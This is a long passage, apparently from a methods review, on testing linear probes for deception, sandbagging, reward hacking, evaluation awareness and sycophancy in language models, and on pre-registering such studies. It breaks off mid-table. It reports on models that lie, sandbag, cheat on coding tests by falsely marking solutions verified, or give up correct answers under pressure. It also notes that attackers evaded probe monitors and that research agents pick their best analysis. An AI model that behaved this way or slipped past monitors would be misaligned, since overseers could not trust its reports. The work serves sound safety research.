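An AUROC of 0.157 means the deceptive response scores higher in only about 16% of pairs. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance can't explain a score that low. A monitor that ranked responses for review with this probe would tend to put the honest ones first.

Multiplying the scores by −1 turns 0.157 into 0.843, but it also turns the same probe's 0.94 on role-play into 0.06. Neither sign works for both datasets, and the researcher needs labelled cases from the new dataset to know which one to use. With those labels, the researcher could train a new probe instead. A reversed score can still suggest a hypothesis, which the researcher would have to test on a third dataset.

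The sign can also change from one model to the next. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on factual questions that Gemma 3 models answered under instructions to be honest or to lie, then tested them on MASK, a benchmark in which models contradict their own beliefs. The transfer AUROC was 0.217 for the 1B model, 0.215 for 4B, 0.753 for 12B and 0.147 for 27B. Flipping the sign based on the 1B and 4B results would have been wrong for the 12B model.

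The choice of layer may matter too. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.606 at layer 15 of 32, whereas the independent researcher's had 0.157 at a layer about a quarter of the way through the same model. The two analyses may differ in other ways, so the layer may not fully explain the gap.

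Yoo and Skapars also showed that a failed transfer doesn't mean the activations lack the information. They trained a probe on sandbagging labels using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, and it scored 0.869. When they used the sandbagging labels only to choose about 14 of those components and fitted the weights on role-play data, the probe scored 0.832. The role-play data could therefore have produced a direction that worked on sandbagging, but ordinary training put its weight on other components.

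In practice a researcher wouldn't have the sandbagging labels, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each component from examples and judge whether it would generalise. Using only the components the language model rated highest raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

### When the labels mean different things

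A transfer score can also be low because the two datasets define the behaviour differently. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements went against the user's request and counted as lies in this dataset. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance, as one would expect if the probe had partly learned to tell truth from falsehood.

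In other datasets the mismatch is harder to see. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning an attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that plays a dishonest character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may be honest. Chughtai had also worked on the 2025 deception probes.

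In Kumar's data, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. The probes separated these examples from the honest ones as well as they separated successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both. This suggests that the probes detect the instruction to deceive. Kumar notes that such a probe might still be useful for monitoring intent, but it can't tell whether the answer is false.

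### Holding out a whole condition

The same thing can happen within one study that pools several experimental conditions. In a study of cheating, a researcher told Gemma-2-2B that it had failed a coding task seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. The model could cheat, for instance by setting a variable that falsely marked its solution as verified. The 17 conditions combined three ways of cheating with different amounts of steering towards emotions such as calm and confidence.

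A researcher trained linear probes to predict whether the model would cheat from its activation at the end of the prompt. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. When the researcher grouped the splits by condition, holding out one whole condition at a time, the AUROCs fell to between 0.49 and 0.52 at every layer.

The high scores came largely from differences between steering conditions in how often the model cheated. For one way of cheating, the rate was 44% under one kind of steering and 4% under the opposite kind. A probe that recognised only the steering would get an AUROC of 0.77 on those two conditions, even with no information about which individual responses cheat. A probe at the end of the prompt can use little besides the steering, because responses to the same prompt under the same steering share one activation.

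Probes for how the model framed its task, such as whether it rationalised the shortcut, did better than chance on a held-out condition in the same test, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.80 at one layer. But the two language models that labelled the responses often gave different framing labels, so those scores are hard to interpret.

### How prompt wording shapes a direction

Many studies build a direction from pairs of prompts that differ only in an instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used the method behind the 2025 deception probes, which places the same factual statement after either an honest or a deceptive system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). Because the statements are identical, a probe can only learn from the effect of the two instructions.

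Researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt explained 71.0%. The layers came from a short list of candidates, so these percentages don't mean that layer choice is always unimportant.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions for evaluation awareness, using six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, combined into 36 pairs around identical task text. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had a similarity of about 0.37.

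The wording also changed whether larger models appeared to show more evaluation awareness, a question on which earlier studies had disagreed. Noël calculated the correlation between a direction's score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models. It ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair of framings, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A correlation across four models is usually very noisy, but the slope for a given pair was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test items. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families.

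Some of this instability may come from the measure these studies use, the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. This measure ignores whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5, so a direction that ranks every case in the wrong order gets the highest possible score.

Noël estimates that researchers would need about nine pairs of framings to compare models reliably, if the models really differ as much as their published scores do. Adding more test items would hardly help, because the models' ranking changes with the framing.

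Directions for evaluation awareness also transfer poorly between test sets. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), four contrastive directions had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 over four benchmarks. One of them scored 0.931 on a single benchmark and would have looked successful if that had been the only test. But all four scored below chance on WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

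### Text-only baselines

A simple way to check for a confound is to measure how well the text alone predicts the labels. The usual baseline counts words and short character sequences, gives more weight to rare ones (TF-IDF), and trains a logistic regression on the result, using the same split as the activation probe.

Noël examined a popular evaluation-awareness test set in which the test-like items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. A classifier using 725 word counts told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" indicated ordinary use. Directions sensitive to format could therefore score well without reflecting any awareness of being tested. Noël also built directions from one earlier study's prompts after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. On average, these directions' scores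 were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the study's published scores.

In some studies of behaviour, text classifiers also perform nearly as well as activation probes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), text classifiers detected sycophantic responses with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. The probes' AUROCs were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher in a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 higher in a Llama model. This leaves little evidence that the probes detected anything beyond wording, though it doesn't prove that they relied on wording, because activations may contain the same information in more than one form.

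Activations sometimes add a lot of information beyond the text. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe content that a safety classifier had missed, depending on the classifier and dataset, while a text baseline caught 7% to 56%. The probes' catch rate was at least 21.6 percentage points higher in all six comparisons.

A baseline should have access to everything that could affect the activation. Kumar's honest and deceptive conditions had different system prompts, which the model had read and the text baseline presumably had not. A baseline that included those prompts could have separated the conditions easily. The gap between the probes' near-perfect AUROCs and the baseline's near-chance score may therefore not be strong evidence of an internal signal.

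Jalal-Kamali checked the probe for clarifying questions in the 70B Llama model with a stronger control than word counts. He trained the same kind of probe on activations from a 1B model given the same prompts. The 1B model hadn't produced any of the responses, but its probe still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, because prompts that draw a clarifying question tend to be more ambiguous. The 70B model's probe reached 0.87. Ambiguity that the 1B model also represents can't explain the difference, but part of it may arise because the 70B model represents the prompts in more detail.

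### How a baseline can create a false positive

*Excess Separability* found that subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's and treating the rest as the model's contribution can produce an effect where none exists. The study compares benchmark items that the model is suspected of having seen with reference items that it presumably has not. In simulations, the two sets differed on the surface but the model had memorised neither, so every detection was a false positive.

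| Features in the baseline | Baseline's accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% |

With more features and the same number of items, the baseline fit more noise and did worse on held-out items. The activation probe's lead grew as a result, although the probe itself hadn't changed. A researcher who added thousands of text features to be thorough would have made a false positive more likely. The same concern applies to *Regime-Conditional Verification*, whose text baseline had up to 100,000 features and an untuned penalty. A weak baseline may explain some of the gap in that study, though the gap is large, at more than 20 points.

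*Excess Separability* avoids the problem by comparing layers with each other. If A is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, B is the baseline's accuracy and the weights w add up to zero, then

Σ w(ℓ) × (A(ℓ) − B) = Σ w(ℓ) × A(ℓ).

The baseline cancels, so its size no longer matters. In the same simulations, this version gave false positives at most 2.5% of the time. It tests whether separability changes with depth in a particular way, so it also requires an estimate of how surface differences alone change with depth. The study estimates this by splitting the reference items into two groups that differ in their text.

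On real models, that estimate was very noisy, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. The study's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075 when the correction was treated as exact, and 0.0745 once its uncertainty was included. Anyone who subtracts a baseline should therefore fix its features beforehand and include its error in the result's error.

### Directions that do transfer

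Some directions work well beyond their training data. The 2025 deception probes were trained on simple facts and reached AUROCs of at least 0.96 on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging in the 70B model. The independent researcher recalculated all nine published AUROCs from the scores that Apollo had released and got the same values. The poor results in small models don't contradict the 70B results, because those probes differed in training data as well as model.

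The 2025 scores are sound for the model and datasets that produced them, but later tests show that they don't establish a general deception detector. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the standard recipe to Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 over ten datasets and was 0.518 on sandbagging. It also flagged harmless fiction. Ying and colleagues found that even in Llama-3.3-70B itself, both their own probes and those from earlier work failed to detect sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

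Ying and colleagues did find that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth, worked on the other four. A probe trained on all their datasets performed well on every one, including sycophantic lying. This shows that a broadly useful direction exists, but the probe passed only a held-out test, because its training set included every kind of test data.

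Ordinary cosine similarity between each probe and one trained on the target dataset accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary more accounted for 98%. This weighted version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It can't replace a transfer test, since it requires a probe trained on the new data.

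More varied training data can help. In Kumar's 27B model, asking for answers in another style, such as that of a pirate, cut the probe's average AUROC from near 1 to 0.485. At a different layer, a probe trained without extra styles scored 0.921 on four such styles. Adding four different styles to the training data raised that score by about 0.06, to 0.983, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer.

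Goodfire reports that its reward-hacking probes also generalise well beyond their training data. The company fitted the direction on synthetic code but used it on realistic agent tasks. Some of the internet text that activated the direction most strongly was about computers designed to do well on speed tests and an image-processing system that hid information to cheat. These examples suggest that the direction represents something broader than a pattern in code.

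### Narrow probes for narrow uses

A direction can be useful even if it works only on some kinds of data. Natarajan and colleagues argue that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for that kind. They wrote system prompts for 16 types, such as concealment, evasion and lying under pressure. On synthetic data where they knew the type in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

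The gains were smaller and less certain on existing datasets. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but that choice used the test scores, which inflates the result. The probe that ranked first on one half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choice reflects a real difference between probes. However, even the best probe for one MASK dataset reached an AUROC of only 0.697.

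Kramár and colleagues took the narrow approach with the cyberattack probes for Gemini. They knew what kind of request they wanted to catch and which changes to expect in real use, so they built test sets for long documents, multi-turn conversations, and attempts to evade the model's safeguards. To improve results on long prompts, they designed probes that respond to the most suspicious part of a text instead of averaging over all of it. They also passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model, and this combination made fewer errors than the probes or the language model alone. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the defences could still get through, and the new probe designs did not significantly reduce their success rate.

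## What does pre-registration add to a held-out set?

A held-out set limits what the fitting procedure can learn from noise, because chance patterns in one set of cases don't recur in the next. Pre-registration adds a limit on what the researcher can choose after seeing the results. The invented study of cheating shows how each can fail without the other.

### One safeguard without the other

In that study, the direction had an AUROC of 1.00 on the first 100 transcripts and 0.52 on 100 new ones. Without a recorded plan, a researcher who saw the 0.52 could reread the new transcripts and decide that hard-coding a single test value isn't cheating, or that the activation should come from the start of the solution instead of the end. Each change would be defensible, and the weights would still come only from the old transcripts. But with 50 cases per group, a direction with no signal reaches an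 AUROC of 0.595 by chance about 5% of the time. Over 20 independent variations, at least one reaches 0.595 64% of the time, and the best averages about 0.61.

Suppose the researcher registers every detail, but plans to score the direction on the same 100 transcripts used to fit it. The registered prediction is an AUROC above 0.9, and the result is 1.00. The researcher changed nothing after registering, but the result is not evidence that the prediction was right about anything beyond those transcripts, because a direction fitted to labels assigned by coin toss would have given the same score.

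A public plan also makes failures easier to find. A researcher with a disappointing held-out score can leave the study unpublished, but if the plan is on record, other people can ask what happened to the study.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine made registration routine first. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers must name a trial's main outcome in advance. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes an early prototype in psychology. In the mid-1970s, the parapsychologist Martin Johnson began a scheme under which a journal reviewed studies before the researchers collected any data. Interest spread much later, after Daryl Bem published apparent evidence that people can see into the future. *Study preregistration* recounts how critics noticed that many mainstream psychology studies used methods similar to his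 and might therefore be just as unreliable.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large heart trials from before and after registration became standard. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the trials, which tested drugs or dietary supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

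In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to pick the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have presented about half of the later trials as successes, close to the earlier rate. Researchers have less room for such choices when the measure is deaths from any cause. On that measure, the number of trials with a benefit fell from 5 of 24 to at most 1 of 25, a smaller decline that was not statistically significant.

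These figures are consistent with registration removing false positives, but they can't establish that it did. Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 is a confound. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative, a shift towards comparing new drugs with effective treatments, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which would make any extra benefit harder to detect. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

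In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers from the same period, using the first hypothesis in each. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

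That gap could have several causes. A registered report fixes the analysis and also guarantees publication, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Researchers may also prefer the format when they doubt a hypothesis, for example when they try to replicate a surprising finding. Scheel and colleagues say only that a reduction in publication bias or false positives is a plausible factor. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons, which grouped registered reports with ordinary registered studies. In one, 64% of the registered studies and 79% of the others had positive results. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%. The smaller gaps might mean that guaranteeing publication matters more than fixing the analysis, or that different people choose each format.

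A careless study can also find nothing, so a lower rate of positive results doesn't prove that the research is better. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study that assessed quality directly. In it, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers on similar topics, and judged the registered reports considerably more rigorous and no less novel.

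### Proposals for machine learning

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, drafted registration questions for several kinds of language research and argued for registered reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) compared NLP with epidemiology, where researchers mostly analyse data instead of running trials. Researchers register a clinical trial before its results exist, but a language dataset may have been public for years, so a registration may not prove that researchers planned their analysis before seeing the data.

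*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed registering in two stages. Before training, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the training and test data, any exclusions, the measure of success and the baselines. After tuning but before testing, the researcher records the final method and random seeds, states whether anyone has accessed the test data, and lists any changes to the first stage. The two-stage format suits activation studies well because most of the tuning happens before the test. The second stage could include the file containing the fitted direction.

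Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six doctoral students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Beforehand, the students received training data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could learn its format without seeing which answers predicted depression. Afterwards, the researchers asked what the students would do about a disappointing test score. Three described returning to the test data in ways that could bias the result, and two of those three thought they could keep updating the registration. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the form improved anyone's analysis, but it suggests that filling in a form doesn't teach people why they should run the test only once.

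The proposal closest to activation studies is Vaccaro's (2026) *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, which covers behavioural experiments on language models. It recommends recording the exact model version, a hash of the weights if they are public, and any reduction in numerical precision. The plan should also contain every prompt word for word, the sampling settings, the retry limit, and the version and instructions of any model used as a grader. Researchers must also decide in advance whether to exclude refusals and malformed answers, retry them, or count them as a category, since this choice can change the result.

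### A sample registration

The plan for an activation study also has to specify the layer, token position, estimator and sign, or a rule for choosing them. In the cheating study, the researcher files the short plan below after fitting the direction and before any new transcripts exist.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at 16-bit precision and temperature 1, with the hash of the weights |
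| Prompts | The attached system prompt and task template, word for word |
| Labels | Code that recognises test inputs or alters the tests is cheating, even if the rest of the solution is genuine |
| Grader | A named model version with the attached instructions and no access to activation scores. A person relabels 30 transcripts, and the study stops if more than 3 labels differ |
| Layer and token | Layer 40 of 80, averaged over the tokens of the final solution |
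| Estimator and sign | Difference in means, cheating minus honest, in the attached file. Cheating should score higher |
| Split | The first 100 transcripts for fitting only. Test tasks are all new, with one transcript per task |
| Exclusions | Transcripts that contain no code or hit the length limit, and no others |
| Sample size and stopping | Run the tasks in the attached order and keep the first 50 transcripts of each kind. Give up after 2,000 tasks. Compute no scores before then |
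| Primary contrast | AUROC of 50 cheating transcripts against 50 honest ones |
| Pass mark | 0.70 |
| Reading of a null | If the whole 95% interval lies below 0.70, the direction fails on new tasks. Any other score below 0.70 is inconclusive. Neither result shows that the activations lack the information |
| Earlier work | Three grader prompts and two definitions of cheating, all tried on the first 100 transcripts |

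The researcher can check the pass mark of 0.70 before filing. A useless direction would reach it about 3 times in 10,000. A direction with a true AUROC of 0.80 would pass about 99% of the time, but one with a true AUROC of 0.65 would pass only 18% of the time. The plan would therefore detect a strong signal but probably miss a weak one, and the researcher should say so before seeing the result. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, any score below about 0.59 counts as a failure under the plan, so the score of 0.52, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.63, fails.

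The stopping rule prevents a less obvious error. A researcher who runs a test at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result will find an effect about 14% of the time when there is none.

### Commits, hashes and registries

A plan is useful as evidence only if others can tell when the researcher wrote it and whether it has changed. The simplest tool is a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file of any size (64 characters with the common SHA-256 method). Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A researcher can therefore publish the hash now and the plan later, and readers can check that the two match.

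A *commit* is a snapshot of a project's files in version-control software such as Git. It includes hashes of the files and a link to the previous snapshot, so anyone who already has a copy can detect a later edit. But the date comes from the researcher's computer, where the researcher can set it to anything, and the owner of a private project can rewrite its whole history. An outside service can supply a trustworthy date by signing the hash when it arrives.

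Registries such as OSF and AsPredicted store a dated copy of the plan. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers can keep a registration private until they are ready to release it. Someone could therefore file several plans and reveal only the successful one. A *locked test* gives stronger protection because another organisation keeps the test labels secret and scores the submissions. Machine-learning competitions have long worked this way. The protection weakens if researchers can submit many times, so the organisation should allow only one attempt.

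The table runs roughly from the weakest record to the strongest.

| Record | What others can verify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the paper | Nothing | Whether any plan existed |
| Private commit | The order of events, if they trust the researcher | Dates and history can be rewritten |
| Hash with an outside timestamp | This exact file existed by that date | The researcher may have stamped several plans |
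| Outside registry | A readable plan existed by that date | The researcher may already have seen results |
| Registered report | Reviewers approved the plan and the journal agreed to publish | The researcher may already have seen results |
| Locked test with one attempt | The researcher could not tune on the test labels | Others still need to check the labels and groups |

Undisclosed pilots are the main weakness of every record except the locked test. Running a clinical trial twice in secret would be extremely expensive, but a researcher can generate 100 transcripts overnight, check the AUROC, register the plan in the morning and present the same transcripts as new. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to declare that data collection hasn't begun and to list the prompts and models they have already tried. A researcher can still lie, but shared logs and raw outputs make lying riskier.

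Vaccaro warns that choosing one prompt from fifteen variants may inflate the risk of a false positive, because the researcher may have picked it for producing the expected pattern. But if the researcher then tests that prompt on tasks that weren't in the pilot, the new score is unbiased for that prompt. The pilot still matters to readers, because the other fourteen prompts may have shown nothing.

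Reusing the pilot's data is more harmful, and so is repeating the registered test until it passes. A strict pass mark limits the harm from repeated tests. If the direction is useless, 20 secret repeats would have a 0.6% chance of producing at least one score above 0.70, compared with a 64% chance of at least one above 0.595. The researcher could also select the test tasks with a public random number released after the registration date, which would make it impossible to run the exact test before registering.

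### Recording departures from the plan

Most plans need some changes. A replication guide from FORRT, a project on training in open research, advises researchers to list every change and explain how it affected the results. Many registries accept amendments and keep the earlier versions.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) gives a detailed example. The study compared two open-weight models with versions altered to remove the direction associated with refusing requests. All of them predicted whether Polish shares would rise or fall. Fafuła recorded a hash of the prompt and froze a dated plan with three predictions before collecting the main data.

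The altered models made more optimistic predictions, as registered. The second registered prediction, that they would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower, failed as written because no model did so in more than 0.2% of its decisions. When Fafuła raised the cutoff to 0.60 after seeing the data, one of the two model families moved in the opposite direction.

The third prediction concerned words that express doubt. The plan named a file that would contain the word list, but nobody created the file before the run. Fafuła therefore reported that result as exploratory and showed how it varied with different lists. Someone who read only the plan might have thought the word list was already fixed. A registration should include every file it refers to, and for an activation study that means the direction, the grader's instructions and the analysis code.

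### A plan that fixed a mistake

A pre-registered analysis can still be wrong. Liang, Yue and colleagues (*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, 2026) studied image classifiers with *routing signals*, internal numbers that describe, for example, which parts of the network handle an image. Probes often predict a classifier's errors better when they receive these signals as well as the classifier's confidence. The researchers asked whether this improvement proves that routing carries extra information.

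To find out, they needed data in which routing was uninformative. They kept each image's real outputs and routing signals but drew new right-or-wrong labels at random, with probabilities calculated from the classifier's confidence. In their protocol, written before they had any results, they called this an exact null.

The code departed from the protocol. It divided the images into five folds and used a slightly different formula for each, so a label's probability depended on the fold as well as the confidence. The researchers later found that two images with identical outputs but different routing had received different probabilities. The argument that routing could carry no extra information about the labels therefore didn't hold for this code. They kept the original counts, explained the problem, and specified a second benchmark with a single formula fitted on separate images.

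On confidence alone, a small neural-network probe appeared to gain from routing in 37% of the original tests and 51% of the repaired ones. A linear probe showed no gain in either. The repair therefore didn't change the main conclusion, though it could have.

Most of the false gains came from another choice in the plan. The researchers kept the version of the neural-network probe with the best validation accuracy, but compared probes by log loss, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities. When they used log loss to select a version from the same training runs, the false detections fell from 50 of 120 to none. However, the corrected comparison was too insensitive to detect a small signal that they had planted in all 40 simulations.

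Liang and colleagues documented their work with commits, SHA-256 hashes and a log of amendments. They note that hashes don't establish statistical validity, but the written protocol let them compare the original claim with the code. Before registering, a researcher can rehearse the complete analysis on simulated data, once with no signal and once with a planted one. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the mismatch between accuracy and log loss. The error in the null was a discrepancy between an argument and its implementation, so someone had to compare the two to find it.

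### Does exploratory research need a plan?

Most interpretability research is exploratory, and a rule that discouraged people from following up surprises would do harm. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory. In the cheating study, the researcher could try any grouping, layer or definition on the first 100 transcripts. The plan covers one comparison on new data. This restriction seems reasonable when a researcher claims that a direction tracks cheating, but a registration would add little to a paper that only describes patterns in a model.

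A single registered analysis is also somewhat arbitrary, since another layer or prompt might have been just as sensible. Researchers can instead register a set of analyses and a rule for combining them. For instance, they could commit to scoring all 80 layers and comparing the best score with a max-statistic null. Vaccaro recommends the same approach for prompts and models, as long as the researcher reports every result in the set.

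Some economists who experiment on language models think that low costs make registration pointless, because sceptical readers can repeat and vary an experiment that takes seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that low costs also make it easy to search for a result, and that published code reveals only the final version of the experiment. Readers would have to spend time and money rediscovering failed versions that the original researcher already knows about. Repeating an activation study also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models.

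### Would a large new test set be enough?

A large enough test set removes most of the benefit of searching through noise. With 2,500 cases per group and no signal, the best score from 720 independent analyses would average about 0.53, compared with 0.76 for 25 cases per group. If someone scores one frozen direction on thousands of new cases, a formal registration adds little protection against luck.

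Even when a held-out set is large enough to make scores precise, pre-registration protects against choosing a comparison for its result. Suppose a researcher can decide after seeing the scores whether the honest transcripts come from easy or hard tasks. If the direction tracks difficulty, one choice may give an AUROC of 0.80 and the other 0.50. With thousands of cases, both scores would be very precise, and the 0.80 would look like overwhelming evidence about cheating. The researcher could prevent this mistake only by committing to one comparison in advance or reporting both.

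In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much fresh data can help when software enforces the order of events. The Google DeepMind team tested automated systems that look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as a tendency to write long summaries. About 40% to 95% of the patterns these systems reported were false.

The researchers then reserved half of each system's queries for testing. After the system proposed its hypotheses, a fixed procedure tested them on new queries and corrected for the number of hypotheses. This reduced the share of discoveries that were false to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. The researchers' own method, DISCO, found more true patterns with the same guarantee by alternating between searching and testing. The system has access to only a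 coarse summary of the evidence so far when it chooses what to test next. The researchers have to fix the statistical rules before the search begins, but they don't have to file them with a registry.

### Research agents that register their own tests

Similar rules could apply to AI agents that carry out whole studies, but at present they seldom do. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents now routinely run significance tests, but that the steps they most often omit include registering the main comparison and disclosing every test they attempted. An agent can quickly try hundreds of analyses and write up the best one, which repeats the error of choosing among 60 layers.

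Some recent projects have adopted parts of pre-registration. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes an agent that chose its own questions and completed five papers with no research input from humans. Fujimura reported all five runs and the 13 development runs before them. During development, the agent chose very different topics when Fujimura reworded the short description of the research area. Readers could not have learned this from the final papers. Liang and colleagues used AI tools to design several of their follow-up experiments and write the specifications before running them, though the researchers took responsibility for the protocols.

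To register its own tests, an agent would need to write the plan, send it to a service outside its control, and only then receive the test labels. The surrounding software could also log every analysis automatically, giving a more complete record of pilots than most people keep by hand. If the agent could edit that log or read the test labels early, its registration would be no stronger than a private commit.

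## What does a pre-registered search for a direction look like?

Language models often give up a correct answer when a user objects to it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether this behaviour corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. They studied eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and registered their pass mark, main comparisons and several predictions in advance.

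Two months earlier, in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) had already tested one such direction in a pilot with 26 cases of giving in and 26 of holding firm, drawn from only 13 questions. A difference-in-means direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an in-sample AUROC of 0.81, and the score was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when they held out whole questions. As the sample grew from 52 cases to 355, the in-sample score at the chosen layer dropped from 0.79 to 0.62, as we'd expect if most of the original separation was noise. With the full data, the held-out scores were 0.58 for the Qwen model and 0.55 for a 1B Llama model. Both were below the registered pass mark of 0.70, which the researchers kept for the larger study.

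### Questions, objections and labels

The November study used 568 factual questions with short answers. In each episode, the model answered a question, the user objected, and the model answered again. The objection was one of four types: simple doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a claim that other people disagree. Each type had five wordings, and each question received one wording of each type.

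If the model's first answer was correct, the episode is a *flip* when the model switches to a wrong answer and a *hold* when it keeps the right one. In an *abandonment*, the model withdraws its answer without choosing another. The direction contrasts flips with holds and excludes abandonments.

Another language model assigned these labels. A simple text search would have missed many flips, because a model that retracts "Mars" in favour of "Venus" usually still mentions Mars. In the earlier study, replacing text search with a language-model grader raised the measured rate of giving in by 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other. At first, the code that read the grader's verdicts searched for "CORRECT", which also matched "INCORRECT", so a 1.5B model got a perfect score on its first answers. In the November study, one of the researchers checked labels on episodes from only the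 two smallest models and disagreed with roughly one in five.

To control for question difficulty, Aamir and Bin Adil used only questions that had produced at least one flip and one hold. They subtracted each question's average hold activation from its average flip activation, then averaged these differences across questions. They took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its second answer.

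### The gate

A direction had to meet two conditions:

1. Its AUROC had to be at least 0.70 when the researchers held out one question at a time and scored its episodes with a direction fitted on the others.
2. That AUROC had to exceed a chance threshold. The researchers shuffled the labels within each question, reran the analysis 20 times, and set the threshold two standard deviations above the average shuffled score.

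If the direction passed, the researchers had to run a follow-up ablation, removing the direction from the activations and measuring whether the model flipped less often.

As a positive control, they used the same procedure to separate prompts that contained an objection from prompts that didn't. It scored 1.000 in all eight models. They conclude that every failure at the gate means the direction is absent, not that the fitting missed it, but the control was too easy to support this. The two kinds of prompt differ in length and format, and the earlier study had found the control direction in the first layers, where such differences are most visible. The procedure could find a difference this obvious and still miss a moderate one.

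With small samples, the search could miss a moderate difference. Suppose the ideal direction had an AUROC of 0.80, the effective dimension was 100 and there were 60 independent cases per group. The fitted direction would then have an average AUROC of only about 0.68 on held-out cases, by the formula for a difference in means mixed with noise, and would fail the gate more than half the time.

### Three passes

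The plan named four of the eight models, and the researchers added the other four as exploratory.

| Model | In the plan? | Matched questions | Best-layer AUROC | Chance threshold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | No | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Pass |
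| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Pass |
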